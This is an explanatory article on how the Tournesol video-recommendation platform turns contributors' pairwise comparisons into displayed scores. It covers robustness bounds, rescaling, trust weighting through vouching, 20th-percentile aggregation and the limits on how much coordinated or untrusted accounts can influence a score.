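Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The proof works because the prior makes the loss curve upwards by at least 1/σ² in every direction. One altered comparison changes the slope of the loss for only two videos, and by a limited amount, so the minimum can't move far. A weaker prior, with a larger σ², allows larger shifts, and without a prior there is no limit.

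Scores also have no limit if the answers are unbounded, as under the Gaussian and Poisson root laws. With two videos, A and B, one comparison, Tournesol's prior and a Gaussian law with variance 1, A's score is r/2.02, where r is the answer, so a mistyped answer of 1,000 gives A a score of 495. Under a Poisson law with λ = 1, the score grows much more slowly, reaching 3.8 for an answer of 1,000 and 7.3 for a million, but it still has no limit. The uniform law avoids this because its answers lie between −1 and 1.

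With Tournesol's prior variance of 50, the bound is about 283 points per changed comparison. A contributor's first comparison, at r = 1, moves the two videos' scores by 5 points each, a Euclidean distance of about 7, so the bound looks forty times too large. In 2026, Fageot and colleagues reduced the constant from 4√2 to 4, which lowers the bound to 200 points.

Some single answers change the scores far more than the first one. Suppose A has beaten ten videos at r = 1, and the contributor has compared those ten with nothing else. A's score is 21.3. The contributor then compares A with a new video and drags the slider to the wrong end by mistake. The new video rises to 16.6 and A drops to 13.6, so the new video now ranks first on the contributor's list. If A had beaten a thousand videos in this way, reversing one of those comparisons would raise the losing video's score from about −0.2 to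 99.4 and shift the whole list by a distance of 109. The bound is therefore loose for ordinary cases but within a factor of two of the shift possible in an extreme one.

The theorem gives little protection against dishonest people, because the bound grows with the number of changed comparisons. Someone who wants to promote a video can enter hundreds of comparisons, all with the slider at its end. Any real limit on that person's influence has to come from how Tournesol combines their scores with everyone else's.

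## How do many people's scores become the one shown on the site?

Two contributors can agree about every video and still get very different raw scores, because they use the slider differently. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues contrasted two accounts, one of which favoured the extremes of the slider. If Tournesol simply averaged the two accounts' scores, that account would largely decide the order of the videos both had judged.

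Raw scores also depend on which videos a contributor chose to compare. Each contributor's raw scores always add up to zero, so someone who compares only excellent lectures has the same average, zero, as someone who compares only dull ones. A lecture with a score of −1 from the first person may be far better than one with a score of 1 from the second.

Tournesol therefore has to put everyone's scores on a common scale before combining them. It also has to limit each person's influence, which calculating raw scores doesn't do.

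### From one calculation to several steps

In 2021 the software fitted everyone's personal scores and the global scores together, by minimising a single loss:

(misfit with all the comparisons) + (sum of w × |personal score − global score|) + (sum of the squared global scores).

The weight w was n/(n + 3), where n is the number of comparisons the contributor had made with that video. Three comparisons gave half of the maximum influence and nine gave three quarters. The middle term uses the plain distance between the scores, so each contributor pulled on a global score with a force of w, however far away their own score was. With many contributors, the global score approached the median.

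When someone had made few comparisons, the joint calculation also used everyone else's data to help estimate that person's scores. Hoang and colleagues considered this better than relying on one person's sparse data. But the calculation did not account for differences in how people use the slider, which the researchers left as an open problem.

The Solidago pipeline, in use since September 2023, first computes raw scores from each contributor's comparisons alone, then rescales, weighs and combines those scores. The *Pipeline* page of Tournesol's software documentation lists the default settings. In June 2026 they still matched those that Hoang and colleagues gave in *Solidago* in 2024.

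### Putting contributors on a common scale

Solidago adjusts for personal style with a method named Mehestan, which finds one multiplier and one shift for each contributor by comparing pairs of people on the videos both have scored. Suppose Ana's raw scores for three videos are 0, 1 and 2, and Ben's are 1, 4 and 7. Every gap between Ben's scores is three times the matching gap between Ana's. Multiplying Ana's scores by 3 gives 0, 3 and 6, and adding 1 makes them identical to Ben's. Real contributors disagree about some videos, so the ratios between gaps vary, and the software takes a middle value that a few odd ratios can't move far.

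The original version of Mehestan compared every contributor with every other. According to the August 2023 version of Hoang and colleagues' paper, this suited Tournesol badly because many contributors had scored so few videos that they overlapped with hardly anyone, which made their multipliers noisy. The calculation would also have become too slow for a server with four processor cores. The 7,000 contributors at the time formed about 24.5 million pairs, and for each pair of contributors the software would have had to go through every pair of videos that both had scored.

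Tournesol instead uses up to 100 contributors as calibrators. In 2023 it chose those who had compared the most videos and had a minimum level of trust. Solidago first aligns the calibrators' scores with one another and then fits everyone else's scores to theirs, which cuts the number of pairs to about 700,000. This gives the calibrators unusual power, because their habits set the scale for everyone. Hoang and colleagues accepted this in 2023 and gave the calibrators a large weight. They put accuracy ahead of security at this step because Tournesol had few active contributors and the scaling did not seem too critical.

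One multiplier per person can't remove every difference in style. Suppose two contributors agree completely, but the cautious one always moves the slider half as far as the bold one. Both compare the same two separate pairs of videos. The bold contributor answers 0.5 and 0.9, which gives the two winners raw scores of 0.86 and 3.09. The cautious one answers 0.25 and 0.45, which gives them 0.38 and 0.74. Matching the bold contributor's scores would require multiplying the first score by 2.3 and the second by 4.2, because the GBT model stretches answers near the ends of the slider.

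### Choosing the zero and the unit

After this rescaling, the scores still lie roughly around zero, which is also the default score for an unrated video. An unrated video would therefore look as good as a typical rated one, even though contributors mostly enter good videos. To correct this, Solidago estimates the 15th percentile of all the contributors' scores and subtracts it from every score. About 15% of the scores are then negative, and an unrated video, at zero, ranks near the bottom of the collection.

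Solidago also sets the unit for the scores. It finds the distance from the median that covers about 90% of them and divides every score by it, so that distance becomes one unit. It doesn't use the standard deviation, the usual choice, because a few huge values can inflate it, and in 2023 many of Tournesol's scores lay more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. In the 2023 version, each score counted in inverse proportion to the number of videos its contributor had compared, so very active people didn't dominate the estimate of the distance.

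### How much each vote counts

An attacker could open many accounts, so Tournesol tries to give more weight to accounts that probably belong to distinct people. It keeps a list of trusted email domains, such as those of EPFL and the World Health Organization, where creating many fake addresses is hard. Gmail is not on the list. A contributor with a trusted address starts with a trust of 0.8 out of 1.

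Contributors can also vouch that someone else is a real person with only one active account. Each vouch passes on a share of the voucher's trust, equal to

0.8 × (the voucher's trust) / (number of people they vouch for + 5).

If a contributor with a trust of 0.8 vouches for one person, that person's trust rises by about 0.11, compared with 0.064 each if the contributor vouches for five people. Hoang and colleagues prove that nobody can add more than 4 units of trust in total to other accounts by vouching, even through long chains of fake accounts that vouch for each other.

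People with no trust still get a vote. On each video, the software raises the votes of less trusted contributors to a common minimum, which is a full vote of 1 if few people have compared the video. The votes added can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the contributors' total trust. Suppose ten contributors, each with a trust of 0.8, have publicly compared a video. The limit is 2.8, and raising all ten to a full vote adds only 2, so each gets a full vote. If 100 untrusted accounts then compare the video too, the minimum drops to 0.028. The new accounts have 2.8 votes in total, and the ten trusted contributors have 8.

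If a contributor judged the video privately, the software halves their vote on it.

### Combining the scores

For each video, Solidago now has a list of rescaled scores. Each score x comes with a vote w and an uncertainty Δ, which is large when the contributor's comparisons say little about where the video belongs. In August 2023 the software combined the scores into the global score m that minimised

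m² / (2 × 0.1) + (sum over contributors of w × √(Δ² + (x − m)²)).

If every Δ is zero, the second part is a weighted sum of distances, and the median is what minimises such a sum. The first part pulls m towards zero, which has little effect when many people have voted but keeps the score small when few have. At the minimum, the pulls balance:

m = 0.1 × (sum over contributors of w × (x − m) / √(Δ² + (x − m)²)).

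Each term in the sum is one contributor's pull on the global score. When the gap between x and m is much larger than Δ, the pull is almost w. It falls to 71% of w when the gap equals Δ, and to 20% when the gap is a fifth of Δ. Someone who has compared a video only once has a large Δ, so they have little effect unless the global score is far from their own. Uncertainty has taken over much of the role that the weight n/(n + 3) had in 2021.

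No pull can exceed w, so one person with a full vote can move the global score by at most 0.1 at this step. This limit holds even if they enter hundreds of extreme comparisons and push their own score for a video very high.

### From the median to the 20th percentile

In 2023 the Tournesol team was interested in penalizing polarizing videos, partly because of Taiwan's experiment with Pol.is, an online tool for public discussion. By 2024 the pipeline used the 0.2 quantile instead of the median. In the formula above, this means an upward pull counts a quarter as much as a downward one. The pulls therefore balance at the 20th percentile, where four times as much voting weight lies above the global score as below it.

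The equation printed in *Solidago* would give the 80th percentile instead of the 20th, which would favour videos that a minority scored highly. Its two cases are almost certainly swapped. Hoang and colleagues write that the 0.2 quantile favours consensus, and the pipeline uses the same estimator with a setting of 0.15 to find the point that 15% of scores fall below. Tournesol's documentation also gives 0.2 as the setting for combining scores.

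The change matters most for videos that divide people. The table shows three imaginary videos, each with 100 full votes and negligible uncertainty.

| Contributors' scores | Global score with the median | Global score with the 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people give 1, 10 give −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 people give 1, 30 give −1 | 1 | −1 |
| All 100 give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The video that 30 people dislike scores higher than the one everybody mildly likes under the median, but far lower under the 20th percentile. A site that wants to recommend videos people can agree on may well prefer the 20th percentile. But it also lets just over a fifth of the voting weight keep a video's score low, whether those voters are sincere or have organised a campaign. A full vote can lower a global score by up to 0.1 but raise it by only 0.025, so Tournesol is better protected against people who promote bad videos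 than against people who try to lower the scores of good ones.

### The number on the screen

The global score m has no fixed upper or lower limit, and the Tournesol team wanted to show numbers between −100 and 100. The last step is therefore

displayed score = 100 m / √(1 + m²).

A global score of 0.5 appears as 45, 1 as 71 and 2 as 89. The formula keeps the order of the videos and reduces the differences between extreme scores. Tournesol recommends a video only if its displayed score reaches 20, which requires a global score of about 0.204.

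Hoang and colleagues illustrate the threshold with two contributors who both want to promote a video. If each can add at most 0.1 to the global score, it can't exceed 0.2, and the displayed score can't exceed 100 × 0.2 / √1.04, or 19.6. Two people therefore can't get a video recommended by themselves. The maximum was exactly 19.6 when the pipeline used the median. With the 20th percentile, each of them can add only 0.025, and together they can raise the displayed score to only about 5.

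The next table gives the highest displayed score a group can produce for a video if every member has a full vote and scores it very highly, and nobody else has compared it.

| People in favour | Ceiling with the median | Ceiling with the 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 28.7 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 19.6 |
| 9 | 66.9 | 22.0 |
| 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| 40 | 97.0 | 70.7 |

Under the current defaults, a video needs at least nine supporters to be recommended, whereas three were enough with the median. In practice it needs more, because uncertainty reduces each person's influence on the score and private judgments count half as much as public ones.

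The same arithmetic gives the combined effect of the limits on votes and on influence. If only untrusted accounts have compared a video, they share at most two votes, so even a thousand of them can't raise its score above 5. A person with full trust who used vouching to the limit could control 5 units of trust. The minimum vote could add another 2.5, for a total of 7.5 votes and a displayed score of about 18, slightly below the threshold.

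This safeguard makes it hard for good videos with small audiences to get recommended. Eight trusted people who all think a lecture is superb can't get it onto the recommendation list, and the typical video on Tournesol has only a few comparisons.

### How the pipeline has been tested

Hoang and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on synthetic data with known true scores, so they could measure how well the global scores recovered them. They simulated 30 users and repeated the tests with 100 random seeds. They were interested in the trade-off between resilience and accuracy, because a tight limit on influence protects the scores from dishonest users but also keeps honest users from moving a score to its correct value. They have published the commands for running experiments on synthetic data, so anyone with the software can try other settings.

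But these tests combined the scores with the median, and the results may not hold for the 20th percentile. With the median, 30 full votes can raise a global score as high as 3, which leaves plenty of room to distinguish good videos from excellent ones. With the 20th percentile, they can raise it only to 0.75, which is displayed as 60. Videos that all 30 users scored above 0.75 would get about the same global score, so scores for the best videos could lose much more accuracy than in the published tests.

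A separate test on 484 videos examined how the choice of quantile affects the ranking of polarizing videos. It is directly relevant to the setting Tournesol now uses, but it can only show how that setting changes the ranking. Whether a divisive video should rank lower is a judgment about the site's purpose, and careful people could disagree about it.

The whole pipeline's security is also less certain than the limit of 0.1 suggests. That limit applies to the step that combines the scores, taking the rescaled scores and votes as given. A dishonest calibrator could influence other contributors' multipliers and shifts, and thereby the scores of videos the calibrator has never compared. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge in *Solidago* that they have no guarantee for the whole pipeline.

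They did not systematically collect feedback from users either. Nobody has reported whether contributors recognise their own opinions in their rescaled scores, or whether viewers prefer recommendations based on the 20th percentile to those that would be based on the median.
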